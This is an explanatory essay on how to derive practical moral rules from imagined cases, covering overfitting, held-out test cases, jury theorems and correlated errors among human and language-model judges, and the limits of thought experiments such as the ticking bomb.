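In *Moral Overfitting*, Audrey Powers extends the worry about overfitting to ethics. One of Immanuel Kant's central principles requires people to treat humanity in every person as an end and never merely as a means, with no distinction between men and women. Yet Kant defended a husband's authority over his wife, which most people around him considered proper. Powers treats Kant's view as a model with an added clause, the husband's natural superiority, that makes it fit the accepted verdict. The clause does further damage when applied elsewhere, because it also seems to justify inequality in pay and public life.

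Powers does not claim that Kant reasoned this way. The example shows that an awkward clause can give someone reason to doubt a verdict before they can see that it is bad. Powers suspects that present-day ethics has similar faults. Philosophers keep revising principles about trolleys to fit new cases, and the index of a recent book by Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under "trolley problem" alone, many with variations.

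But a preference for simple rules can lead us to discard the wrong verdict. The rule "never disclose anything" is simpler than the counsellor's, and it makes her verdict about the man with the knife an outlier. Almost nobody would give up that verdict to save the rule. There is also no agreed list of correct moral verdicts to test either rule against. Powers therefore proposes restricting which cases philosophers use to revise their principles, instead of trying to identify the correct verdicts. That avoids some arguments about outcomes, but people who dislike a verdict may find reasons to exclude the case.

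### Why a moral rule should be simple

There is no obvious reason for morality to be simple. People owe different things to clients, relatives and strangers, and a rule that ignores those differences may be simple but badly wrong. Powers allows simplicity to decide only between moral models that are equally good in every other relevant way. Williamson replies that any scientist whose model has too many parts can make the excuse that "it may just be complicated". That is true, but in some sciences new observations eventually show whether the excuse was justified, and in ethics they may not.

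Learning theory offers a better argument for simple rules, one that holds even if the truth is complex. Fifty cases can't support a rule with six clauses, even if the correct rule has six, because too many other six-clause rules would fit the same fifty verdicts. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson quote Vapnik's advice that someone who knows the true degree of a curve should often fit a simpler curve when observations are few. The simpler curve is false but may predict better. Likewise, a drafter with few cases can prefer a short rule as a practical guide without believing that it captures everything that matters. The argument is less useful to a philosopher looking for the true principle.

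Modern AI systems have enormous numbers of adjustable parameters and still predict well, which may seem to undermine the case for simplicity. Williamson answers that these systems learn from vast sets of mostly accurate data, and that their makers want successful predictions more than an intelligible theory. He adds that a system trained on people's answers to philosophical cases might learn to answer as people do, including the errors caused by their heuristics. His point about intelligibility matters less to a drafter, who may be content with good predictions. But she has fifty verdicts rather than millions, and her staff need a rule they can remember.

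### Looking for reasons and missing exceptions

Rules can also be too simple for the verdicts, and one cause is trying to explain the verdicts. Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder studied this in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013). Participants learned to categorise artefacts in one experiment and people in the other, and the researchers asked some of the participants to explain why each item belonged to its category. Explaining encouraged them to look for broad patterns, which often helps people learn but made learning harder when the pattern had exceptions.

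These participants had correct answers to learn, whereas a drafter supplies her own verdicts and can change the ones that don't fit. She may therefore be even more likely to lose an exception. If she explains her first four verdicts as protecting people from harm, she may treat the client who wants his doctor told about his drinking as another case about harm and not notice that his consent made the difference. The experiments don't measure how often this happens when people write rules. She can guard against it by recording all her verdicts before explaining any of them and marking those she feels sure about. If she later overrules a marked verdict, she will at least know she is doing so.

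A drafter can thus add too many clauses or too few, and either rule may seem right to her while she is looking at the cases she used to write it. She can learn more by testing the rule on cases she set aside.

### Held-out cases

A held-out case is one that the drafter sets aside while forming the rule and uses only to test it. Suppose the counsellor expands her six cases to sixty and records a verdict on each. A colleague then removes twenty at random before the counsellor looks for a rule. The colleague should remove each story with all its variants, because a rule that fits one version of a stabbing will probably fit the others too.

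Using only the remaining forty cases, she arrives at the same revised rule as before. It allows disclosure if the client agrees, or if telling someone would help prevent serious and likely harm to another person. She then applies the rule to the twenty held-out cases, and it gets eighteen right. The table shows four of the twenty, including both errors.

| Held-out case | Her recorded verdict | Revised rule yields |
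|---|---|---|
| A client's sister is about to poison her husband, and the client begs the counsellor to tell nobody | disclose | disclose |
| A client has cheated on his taxes for years | keep silent | keep silent |
| A client says that she will take an overdose tonight | disclose | keep silent |
| A client who is very drunk agrees that the counsellor may tell his employer about his affair | keep silent | disclose |

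Two errors in twenty suggest an error rate of about 10%. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 28% at the usual 95% confidence, even if the cases were a random sample of the ones she will meet. The errors are probably more useful to her than the percentage. One shows that she forgot about clients who endanger themselves, and the other shows that agreement is not always real consent.

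Held-out cases also give a stronger guarantee than the same number of cases used to form the rule, because she could not adjust the rule to fit them. If she had chosen among 1,000 candidates and fitted all forty working cases perfectly, the bound would have been 9.9/40, or 25%. If the chosen rule had then fitted all twenty held-out cases, the bound would have been 3.0/20, or 15%, because she tested only one candidate on them.

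To repair the two errors, she changes "another person" to "anyone" and adds that the client must be in a fit state to agree. The new rule fits all twenty held-out cases, but because she wrote it to fit them, its perfect score is no evidence of how well it will do on other cases. The repairs may well be good, but she needs new cases to test them.

The same thing happens more slowly if she keeps testing new versions on the same twenty cases and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose she tries ten versions, each of which would be wrong on one case in ten in the long run. Each version has a 12% chance of passing all twenty cases by luck. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 73%. Versions of a single rule tend to share their errors, which lowers that figure, but if she can see which cases failed, she will reach a perfect score much faster than she would by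 luck.

Writing ten versions in advance raises the number of candidates in the bound from one to ten, which weakens the guarantee from 15% to 26%. If she writes each version after seeing how the last one did, she has to count every version she might have written had the results been different, and the guarantee soon becomes useless. She can slow this down by having the colleague keep the cases and report only the number of errors, but she will eventually need a fresh set of cases.

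Powers doubts that held-out cases will help much in ethics, because it isn't clear which cases to hold back or whether philosophers have enough good ones to spare. Choosing the cases at random largely solves the first problem. The second is less serious for imagined cases than for most kinds of data, because a few colleagues can write twenty new ones in an afternoon. But the new cases, and the proportions of each kind, will still be imagined, so a rule that does well on them may still do poorly in the clinic.

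The greater difficulty is that the same judge also gives the held-out verdicts. If she misjudged a case through carelessness and wrote a clause to fit it, held-out cases may well expose the clause, because she is unlikely to repeat the mistake. But they will not expose an error she makes every time. If clients who have been violent always make her angry, her anger will have influenced the held-out verdicts as much as the others, and a rule that is too harsh on those clients will pass the test.

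## Consulting others

A colleague who doesn't share the counsellor's anger at violent clients may notice that her rule is too harsh on them. She could not have discovered this by testing the rule against her own held-out verdicts. Colleagues can also judge the same cases, describe cases she hadn't thought of, or object to the rule itself.

Getting more people's verdicts on the same cases reduces verdict noise and corrects for personal quirks, because one person's odd answer rarely outvotes ten ordinary ones. But she needs new cases to fill the gaps in her set, and one colleague who used to counsel bus drivers might have been enough to tell her about hidden blackouts. Objections can correct the rule even when the verdicts behind it are sound. For example, the objection that "likely" is too strict when the harm is death doesn't change her six verdicts, but it changes what the rule implies in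 many cases that nobody has described.

A single person can supply a new case or a good objection, whereas extra verdicts are useful because there are many of them. How much they help depends on how accurate the judges are and how often they make the same mistakes.

### How much a majority adds

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about majorities in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its assumptions. A question has two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each of *n* judges picks the correct one with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and the judges' errors are independent. If *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is:

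P = sum, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* judges are right. The probability rises with *n* and approaches 1, because the verdicts are independent and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If 11 judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 judges, it is right about 98% of the time.

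By the same arithmetic, a majority vote lowers accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each counsellor is right only 40% of the time on some confusing kind of case, a majority vote of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and the drafter would do better to ask just one of them. Weak judges can also lower the accuracy of a strong one. If a counsellor who is right 90% of the time takes a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the three together are right only 79% of the time.

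The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. Some philosophers doubt that moral questions have one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the answer need not be independent of all human opinion, and that a standard a society had already settled on would be enough. A clinic that only wants to know which rule its staff would accept doesn't need the theorem, because counting votes answers that question directly.

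### When judges make the same mistakes

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops judges from copying one another, but they may still have had the same training, read the same professional code and heard the same news stories. When one judge is wrong, these shared influences usually make the others more likely to be wrong too. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one judge's errors don't help predict another's and 1 if they always err together.

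If each judge's error has variance σ², the average error of *n* independent judges has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the variance is σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller number of independent judges gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Twenty judges whose errors correlate at 0.3 are therefore worth 20/6.7, or about three. The table gives the effective number for some other panels.

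| Judges | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

*Odds Law* (2026), a preprint on how groups solve problems, shows that the effective number of independent sources in a panel never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the panel. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the limit is about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already found, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

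The formula describes how much the panel's average verdict varies, so it is only a rough guide to how often a majority is right. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula is exact for the average of raw errors only if the judges' errors all have the same variance. A drafter can still conclude from the formula that, if her nineteen colleagues all trained at the same school, one outsider will probably teach her more than a twentieth colleague from that school.

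### Errors that come from the description

A large panel can reach the right answer even when its judges' errors are correlated. According to *Odds Law*, this depends on how shared influences affect each judge. If they make cases harder but still leave each judge more likely to be right than wrong on every case, the majority of a large enough panel will be right, although it takes more judges. If they make each judge more likely to be wrong than right on some cases, the majority of a large panel will get those cases wrong, and adding judges makes that more certain.

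Dietrich and List (2004) reached a similar conclusion about courts in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that jurors respond independently to whether the defendant is guilty, but real jurors respond to the same witnesses and documents, which may be misleading. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

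Everyone consulted about an imagined case has the same evidence, because the description is all there is. Nobody on the panel can ask the client what he meant or hear how he said it. If the description leads every reader to picture the client as more dangerous than such clients usually are, consulting a hundred readers won't correct the error. The effects of wording on both philosophers and other people are shared errors of this kind.

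Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a drafter's descriptions are fair and 20% are misleading. Each judge is right on 90% of the fair ones but only 20% of the misleading ones, so a single judge is right 76% of the time overall. A majority vote of eleven judges is right about 80% of the time, and so is a majority vote of eleven thousand. On the misleading cases, the majority of the eleven will be wrong about 99% of the time, often by a wide margin that looks like strong evidence.

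Varying the description of a case helps more than adding judges. The drafter can ask several people who have met such clients to write the case in their own words, then give each version to a different group of judges. If the majorities differ, the wording influenced at least one of them, or one version contains a fact that another lacks. Any fact that all the versions leave out will still go unnoticed.

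### Discussion before voting

Discussion makes judges' errors more alike, which Condorcet's theorem seems to suggest is a reason to avoid it, but it also lets them share facts and arguments. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of discussion on 5,180 people in the audience at an event in Buenos Aires, using questions about quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower.

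Everyone first answered eight questions alone, with twenty seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and answered four of the questions together, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight alone again. The main analysis used the 1,400 people in the 280 groups whose five members all gave complete answers.

The average of four groups' answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial answers. On questions the groups had not discussed, averages of the revised answers improved by less than 3%, so having a second chance to think does not explain the gain. The groups also did more than average their members' first guesses. Their answers were more accurate than those produced by seven simple ways of combining those guesses, including taking the median and following the most confident member. In a second experiment with 100 students, participants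 rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of what their groups had done.

A single group's answer, however, was no better than the average of five separate people's first answers. Discussion brought answers within each group closer together but moved the groups' answers further apart, so the errors of different groups partly cancelled out. Navajas and colleagues found that averaging five revised answers from five different groups was more accurate than averaging the first answers of the whole audience. For a clinic with twenty staff, this suggests holding four separate discussions rather than one large meeting.

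These were questions of fact whose answers anyone could look up. Navajas and colleagues limited their conclusion to general knowledge, where it is easy to tell which choice is correct. Their result probably also applies to factual questions behind a confidentiality rule, such as how often people who make threats act on them. It is much weaker evidence about whether preventing a likely injury justifies breaking a promise. If five counsellors come to agree on that, they may have found the better argument or merely deferred to the most senior of them, and they cannot look up the correct answer to check.

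*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews some later studies of groups with strong prior opinions. A 2019 study found that social influence made politically biased crowds more accurate and less polarised. A 2023 study found that the outcome depended on how strong the bias was, and that small groups were more likely than large ones to be accurate. The small groups' advantage fits the reversed form of Condorcet's theorem, in which a larger group of mostly mistaken people is more reliably mistaken. Lower polarisation is harder to interpret on moral questions, because researchers can usually report only that people converged, whereas on factual questions they can check whether people converged on the right answer.

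### Testing public verdicts against theories

If the public can share a mistake, a drafter who consults the public needs a check besides the number of people who agree. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) proposed using moral theories as the check. Its main example is how to program driverless cars for crashes in which someone is bound to die. The Moral Machine, an online survey, had collected more than 40 million choices about imagined crashes of this kind.

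Researchers first screen the public's verdicts. They check that the answers don't depend on the order or wording of the questions, that participants understood the cases and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what people do. For example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down's syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. The two groups may differ, because many women who receive the diagnosis have chosen to be tested. Researchers could measure such gaps in small studies and use them to correct large surveys.

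Policymakers and experts then compare the remaining verdicts with several moral theories that philosophers take seriously. Citizens' juries may discuss the issues first. The procedure is meant to produce a policy, so unlike John Rawls's method, it does not try to revise the theories until one fits. A public preference gains support from each theory that is consistent with it. Policymakers discard any preference that conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is.

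Savulescu and colleagues applied this to three preferences from the survey. The table compares those preferences with three ethical approaches. Under the Kantian approach, as a German government commission interpreted it, nobody may trade one person's rights for another's benefit. Under utilitarianism, the right choice is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Under contractualism, it is the one people would choose if they did not know who they would be in the crash.

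| Public preference | Kantian commission | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | no, if it means swerving into people not involved | yes | yes |
| Save younger people | no | yes | plausibly |
| Save women over men | no | no | no |

The preference for saving women is therefore rejected, even though people around the world share it. The preference for saving younger people is harder to handle because the theories disagree about it. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for resolving such conflicts. They suggest giving more weight to the theories that better reflect what the public thinks, but this makes the result depend on popularity again, when the theories were supposed to check it.

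They also discuss earlier research by one of them, in which people always chose to save someone without a disability over someone with one, even when the disability was mild. A factual error may be part of the reason. Most people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled, and disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives. Surveying more people would have repeated the error, but someone who knew the research on disabled people's lives could have corrected it with a single objection.

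Critics object to giving public verdicts any such role. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* points out that a view's popularity need not be evidence that it is right, and that public support for a racist policy does little or nothing to justify it. The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine survey "useless" for deciding how cars should behave. Savulescu and colleagues accept that popularity alone cannot justify a policy, but reply that moral theories also depend on intuitions. These come from a small number of philosophers, who may have unusual lives and whose judgments can also be affected by how a case is worded. They add that in a democracy, public support is one reason in favour of a policy.

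This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore the public, but it doesn't show that the public's verdicts are accurate. How well the procedure protects against a widespread prejudice depends on the theories and the people who apply them. Those people also have to decide whether to revise the intuition or the theory when the two conflict. A later account of the method, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, concedes that it is not exactly clear how to make that decision. A drafter can use the theories to spot suspicious verdicts, but when they disagree she still has to rely on her own judgment.

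### Writing policies by arguing over cases

In a survey, the public judges cases, but someone else writes the rule. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied groups that both judged cases and wrote the rules. They built a website where community members propose policies, attach imagined or real cases to them, and vote on whether each case should be allowed, regardless of the current policy. Members also label what the current policy implies for the case. If the label conflicts with the majority vote, the site suggests that the policy may need editing.

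This separates disagreement about a case from disagreement about the wording of a rule. In one example, a draft policy allowed students to brainstorm with artificial intelligence (AI) if the ideas "ultimately come from students themselves". Another student added a case that they thought acceptable but the draft would forbid. Others agreed, the site flagged the conflict, and someone rewrote the policy. The participants were carrying out the counsellor's procedure together, with some supplying cases that exposed faults in other people's rules.

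Kuo and colleagues tested the site over three days with 68 students in two university courses, who were writing rules for using AI in their coursework. They randomly divided each class into two groups. One group used the full site, and the other used a version without the case features, though its members could still mention cases in discussion. At the end, each group voted on its own policies. The researchers counted a policy as having majority support if votes for it exceeded votes against it by more than half the number of students in the group. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when votes are evenly split.

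| | Course 1, without case features | Course 1, full site | Course 2, without case features | Course 2, full site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Policies proposed | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Policies with majority support | 7 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| Share with majority support | 23% | 74% | 37% | 73% |
| Average disagreement | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The groups that used the full site agreed more in both courses. But in the second course, they produced only one more well-supported policy than the other group, and most of the difference in percentages arose because they proposed fewer policies that failed. Students who used the full site also found it easier to understand why people disagreed. They made 32% of their additions and edits in response to specific cases someone else had shared, compared with 19% in the other groups. The full site also included AI assistants,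 so the cases were not the only difference, but students hardly used the assistants.

University students from outside the courses then rated the policies without knowing how each set had been written. Their ratings did not differ statistically significantly between the two versions. Some found the policies from the full site clearer about what was allowed, while others found them too long to keep track of. One instructor thought they were more nuanced but more repetitive. One would expect this if some groups had added clauses to fit particular cases, but the study does not show that they overfitted.

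The main text of the paper reports no trial of the policies on new cases. The results show that discussing cases can help a group agree on a rule, but not that the rule generalises better. The researchers could fairly easily have tested this, because the site already collected votes on cases separately from policies. They could have held back twenty cases, asked the students to vote on them, and asked outsiders to apply each group's policies to them. The policy whose answers matched the votes more often would have generalised better, at least by the students' own standards.

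### Asking language models

A drafter can now put a case to many language models in minutes. If the models' errors were independent, this would be an easy way to get a large jury. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 measured how independent the errors are, mostly on tasks with known right answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Their errors were more alike if the models had features in common or were more accurate. Choosing the best available models may therefore give a drafter advisers that are less independent of each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best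 single model.

The resulting effective numbers are small. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 model judges that checked labels for online shopping data. Their errors correlated at 0.36, so by the formula they were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges built on models of the same family and 0.34 between families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families together did not do meaningfully better than the best one alone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people whose errors correlate at 0.2.

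Adding more models doesn't solve this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when a common factor influences the errors of equally accurate models, the error rate of their majority vote stays above a fixed level greater than zero, however many models vote. On its assumptions, if each model is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores that determine their errors correlate at 0.5, a majority vote of even an unlimited number of models will be wrong about 12% of the time.

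A panel with a small effective number can still outperform each of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers that used the same model with different inputs reached 87.7% by majority vote, more than any reached alone. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were ones the other two didn't make. So a drafter who wants votes from models should use different model families and give them different information. She should also compare the majority vote with the best single model on cases whose answers she trusts.

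There is less evidence about values. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave many models a standard psychological questionnaire about which moral concerns matter to the respondent. The models differed from one another and from a representative human sample, and the differences were larger for more capable models. Models may therefore be less uniform on moral questions than on factual ones. But their disagreement doesn't make their average answer correct, and if they all differ from people in the same direction, that average will be a poor guide to what people would decide.

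Models may be more useful for finding cases and objections than for voting. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, although the majority often wasn't. That is little help to someone who can't tell which model is right. But a counsellor can often see that an unfamiliar case matters once she hears about it, and then judge it herself. Models that make the same errors may also overlook the same cases, though. Some students who used PolicyCraft preferred to discuss real cases from their own lives because, as one put it, the AI-generated ones were "quite similar and less reliable".

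## Applying the rule to a case with features nobody imagined

However many colleagues a drafter consults, her staff will sooner or later meet a client whose situation has a feature that she and her colleagues never imagined. Her rule may give the wrong verdict on this client even if all her verdicts on the imagined cases are correct and the rule reproduces every one. Real life may contain a different mix of cases from the one she imagined, and the new feature may also change how much the familiar features matter.

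Social scientists assess an experiment's internal and external validity separately, a distinction that Sartori (2023), in *Putting the ‘Experiment’ back into the ‘Thought Experiment’*, traces to Donald Campbell in 1957. An experiment has internal validity if what the experimenter changed produced the result, and external validity if the result also holds elsewhere. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, describes researchers who alter only the hair colour in a candidate's photograph and find that it slightly affects whether people say they would vote for her. Even if the experiment is faultless, hair colour may make no difference in a real election, where voters know much more about the candidates.

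The philosopher James Wilson applied this distinction to ethics in *Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments* (2016) and argued that external validity is the harder problem. A drafter can improve the internal validity of an imagined case by removing distractions and settling every doubtful detail, so it is clear which features led to her verdict. But these changes also make the case less like the cases her staff will meet.

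*Embracing complexity* (Wilson, 2014) compares ethics with medical research. After the Second World War, many people assumed that discoveries in basic science would lead to new treatments almost automatically. Researchers later found that discoveries often went unused, and that practical problems sometimes led to basic discoveries. Wilson thinks it is a similar mistake to assume that clarity about simple cases will automatically help with complicated ones. He wants philosophers to use real cases to correct their conclusions about simple ones, as well as the reverse.

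One of his examples concerns organ donation in Britain. An official taskforce saw the case for treating everyone as a donor unless they opted out. But the prime minister, Gordon Brown, had publicly supported the idea, and he was so unpopular that agreeing with him might have reduced support for the taskforce's other proposals. This was one reason it decided against recommending the change. Someone imagining cases about organ donation would be unlikely to include the prime minister's popularity.

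### What the description settles in advance

In the counsellor's first imagined case, the client plans to stab his former business partner on Friday, and this is true by stipulation. In the clinic, she can only infer what a client intends from what he says and how he says it, and she may be wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten clients in every thousand plan an attack. The counsellor recognises eight of them and wrongly suspects 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people. She suspects about 58 clients in total, of whom eight, or 14%, are dangerous. Her verdict on the imagined case was about a client who was certain to be dangerous, so she can't use it to decide what to do about a client who is probably harmless and may never trust a counsellor again if she calls the police.

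The description also implied that telling someone would help. In a real case, the partner may have moved away, or the police may decline to act. If a warning prevents the attack only half the time, she prevents about four attacks for every 58 confidences she breaks. She may still decide this is worth it, but it is a different decision from the one she made about the knife.

The best-known example of this problem is the ticking bomb. The authorities have captured a terrorist who knows where a bomb is, and torturing him will reveal its location in time to save many lives. Most people who consider this case accept the torture. Furman (2021), in *What Use Are Real-World Cases for Philosophers?*, draws on work by Vittorio Bufacchi and Jean Maria Arrigo, who argue that people reverse this verdict once the missing details are added. Prisoners under torture often say whatever they think will make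 it stop, and some deliberately mislead their captors. Torture is unlikely to save anyone if the information it produces is probably false.

Furman explains the mistake by comparing it with a laboratory experiment. A scientist who wants to know whether striking a match causes a flame might remove everything that could interfere, including the air. She would then conclude, wrongly, that it doesn't. Furman calls oxygen a support factor, something that has to be present for the cause to have its effect. Philosophers who simplify a case to remove distractions can also remove support factors without noticing. In the counsellor's case, one support factor is that somebody can act on the warning.

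### When features change each other's force

Adding more detail would not solve the problem if the effect of each detail depended on the others present. James Rachels used two cases to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones goes into the bathroom intending to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. The two men seem equally bad, though only Smith killed anyone. Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in other cases either, including those of doctors who help patients to die.

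Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to this kind of argument. As Stoner and Swartwood (2017) explain in *Fanciful Examples*, it depends on the assumption that a feature that makes a difference anywhere makes a difference everywhere. Kagan offered another pair of cases. In one, Ludwig sees Sylvia drowning but does not rescue her, because the rocks would damage his boat. In the other, his boat is about to hit her, and he does not steer away, for the same reason. Here too the difference is between killing and letting die, but most readers think the second case is worse. The distinction may therefore matter in the boat cases and not in the bathroom cases.

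Kagan's title refers to the assumption, which Williamson also criticised, that each feature adds or subtracts the same amount whatever other features are present. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives an everyday exception, in which tasty ingredients make a disgusting dish.

The same thing can happen when a drafter changes one feature at a time. In the table, the client has written out a plan to stab his partner, and the counsellor has seen it. The drafter tests whether the client now says he has given up the plan and whether he often lies to the counsellor.

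| Says he has given up the plan | Often lies to her | Prediction from changing one feature at a time | Her verdict when she judges the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | (original case) | disclose |
| yes | no | (first test) | keep silent |
| no | yes | (second test) | disclose |
| yes | yes | keep silent | disclose |

Her first test shows that giving up the plan changes the verdict, and her second suggests that lying makes no difference. She would therefore expect to keep silent about a lying client who says he has given up the plan. But when she considers that client directly, she sees that she has little reason to believe him and that the written plan still exists.

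The arithmetic shows why her tests missed this. Let *r* be 1 if the client says he has given up the plan and 0 if he does not, let *l* be 1 if he often lies and 0 if he does not, and suppose that she should disclose when the score is above zero:

score = 3 − 4*r* + 0*l* + 4*rl*

Changing one feature at a time can reveal the −4 and the 0 but not the last term, because *r* times *l* is zero unless both features are present. When both are present, the last term makes the score 3 rather than −1.

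She could try to replace the last term with a separate weight for lying, such as 2. The liar who says he has given up the plan would then score 1, which gives the right verdict. But the weight would also add 2 to the score of every other client who lies. A client whose case otherwise scored −1 would keep his confidentiality if he was honest but lose it if he was a liar, even if he lied about something else.

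Jonathan Dancy holds that reasons behave like this in general. On this view, called holism, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. In one of his examples, borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. In the same way, dishonesty is a reason to doubt what a client says, so it makes a client who boasts about violence seem less dangerous and one who claims to have calmed down seem more dangerous.

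In *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, Dancy concludes that it is "hopeless" to extract principles from imagined cases and apply them to real ones. As *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) puts it, a feature's importance in an imagined case does not establish that it is equally important in a real one. Dancy still thinks both imagined and real cases are useful as a checklist of features that might matter.

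### Defaults and tests for interaction

Dancy's conclusion is too pessimistic for most practical rules. Holism implies that any feature could count differently in a new case, but a drafter needs to know how often that happens. A serious risk of death counts in favour of disclosure in nearly every case a counsellor will meet, even if a philosopher can construct an exception. Dancy himself allows that some features count one way by default, unless something else in the case interferes. A drafter can write a rule around these defaults and list the exceptions she knows about.

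She can also look for exceptions by testing features together. With ten yes-or-no features, the original case, ten single changes and 45 double changes make 56 cases, out of 1,024 possible combinations. Software testers, who face the same problem, have found that six well-chosen cases are enough for every pair of the ten features to appear in all four of its combinations. If her rule gives the wrong verdict on one of the six, she may need further variants to find out which pair is responsible.

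Neither method covers groups of three features that matter only together, and there could be 120 such groups. More seriously, both methods test only features already on her list. They could have revealed the problem with the liar only if she had thought of lying.

Some philosophers would say that the features on her list are the wrong ones to add up. Schwarz defends addition in *Is value additive?*, but he starts from things that people value for their own sake, such as being free from pain. The client's lies and promises matter only because of what they suggest about the danger to the partner. A rule about danger gives the right verdict in all four rows of the table without a special term for lying.

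This is a good reason to use words such as "likely harm" in a rule. But the person applying the rule then has to estimate the danger from the lies, the promises and the written plan together. New staff may find that harder than following a list of observable features.

### Outlandish cases

Interactions are especially worrying when an imagined case is very unlike ordinary life. In one of Judith Jarvis Thomson's analogies for pregnancy, seeds drift through the air and grow into people if they take root in someone's carpet. A woman fits the best screens she can buy, but a seed gets in anyway. Dowding notes that readers may reasonably ask whether these plants are people, and whether everyone in that world began life in a carpet. Readers who silently answer these questions differently are judging different cases. Dowding cites Jakob Elster's view that we can't trust intuitions about stories that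 are too fantastic. He adds that even when an intuition is sound, the features may combine differently in the actual world.

Psychologists also worry about how seriously people take such cases. In *Revisiting External Validity* (2014), Bauman, McGraw and colleagues surveyed students about the man on the footbridge, and 63% said they had laughed at least a little.

Stoner and Swartwood defend outlandish cases. They argue that any case, realistic or not, must meet three requirements to change somebody's mind. Readers must be able to reach a definite verdict, they must still hold it after some reflection, and it must really conflict with the belief under attack. A strange case can meet all three. In one of their examples, an alien with seven legs and a snout lands on Earth and politely asks the way to the library. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to kill and eat the alien, and that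 verdict conflicts with the belief that only humans matter morally.

Stoner and Swartwood also show that a case can fail for reasons unrelated to its strangeness. Derek Parfit imagined a collapsing building in which someone could save their child by destroying one of a stranger's legs and save themselves by destroying the other. They could not decide what to think about this case because it is complicated and leaves out important facts, such as why the stranger refuses to help. Rachels's bathroom cases produce a clear verdict, but it conflicts only with the belief that killing is always worse than letting die, which few of his opponents hold.

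This defence works for refuting a principle, which is much easier than writing a rule. One clear exception, however strange, refutes a principle that is supposed to hold in every possible case. A rule for a clinic only has to work well on the cases that staff will actually meet, and an imagined alien is no evidence about those.

Both sides of the dispute accept that imaginary cases should not settle policy. In the 1970s Henry Shue criticized the ticking-bomb scenario, saying that "artificial cases make bad ethics". He later changed his advice to "do not base any institutional preparations on imaginary cases", which Stoner and Swartwood call exactly right. They think the scenario shows that torture is not wrong in every conceivable situation, but does not settle any question of policy. *Defusing Dangers of Imaginary Cases* (2012) similarly argues that the scenario fails as a counterexample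 to anti-torture policies.

Taken literally, Shue's advice would stop a clinic from using even the imagined case of the client with the knife. But the clinic has to write its rule before anyone is stabbed, and it can at least check its imagined cases against what it knows about real clients.

Scientists also use unrealistic cases, and Dowding explains why theirs carry over better to real ones. The principle of the lever describes a rigid, frictionless beam, which does not exist. But an engineer can calculate how much friction and bending will change the result and leave a margin for them. There is usually no comparable way to calculate how much a missing detail will change a moral verdict.

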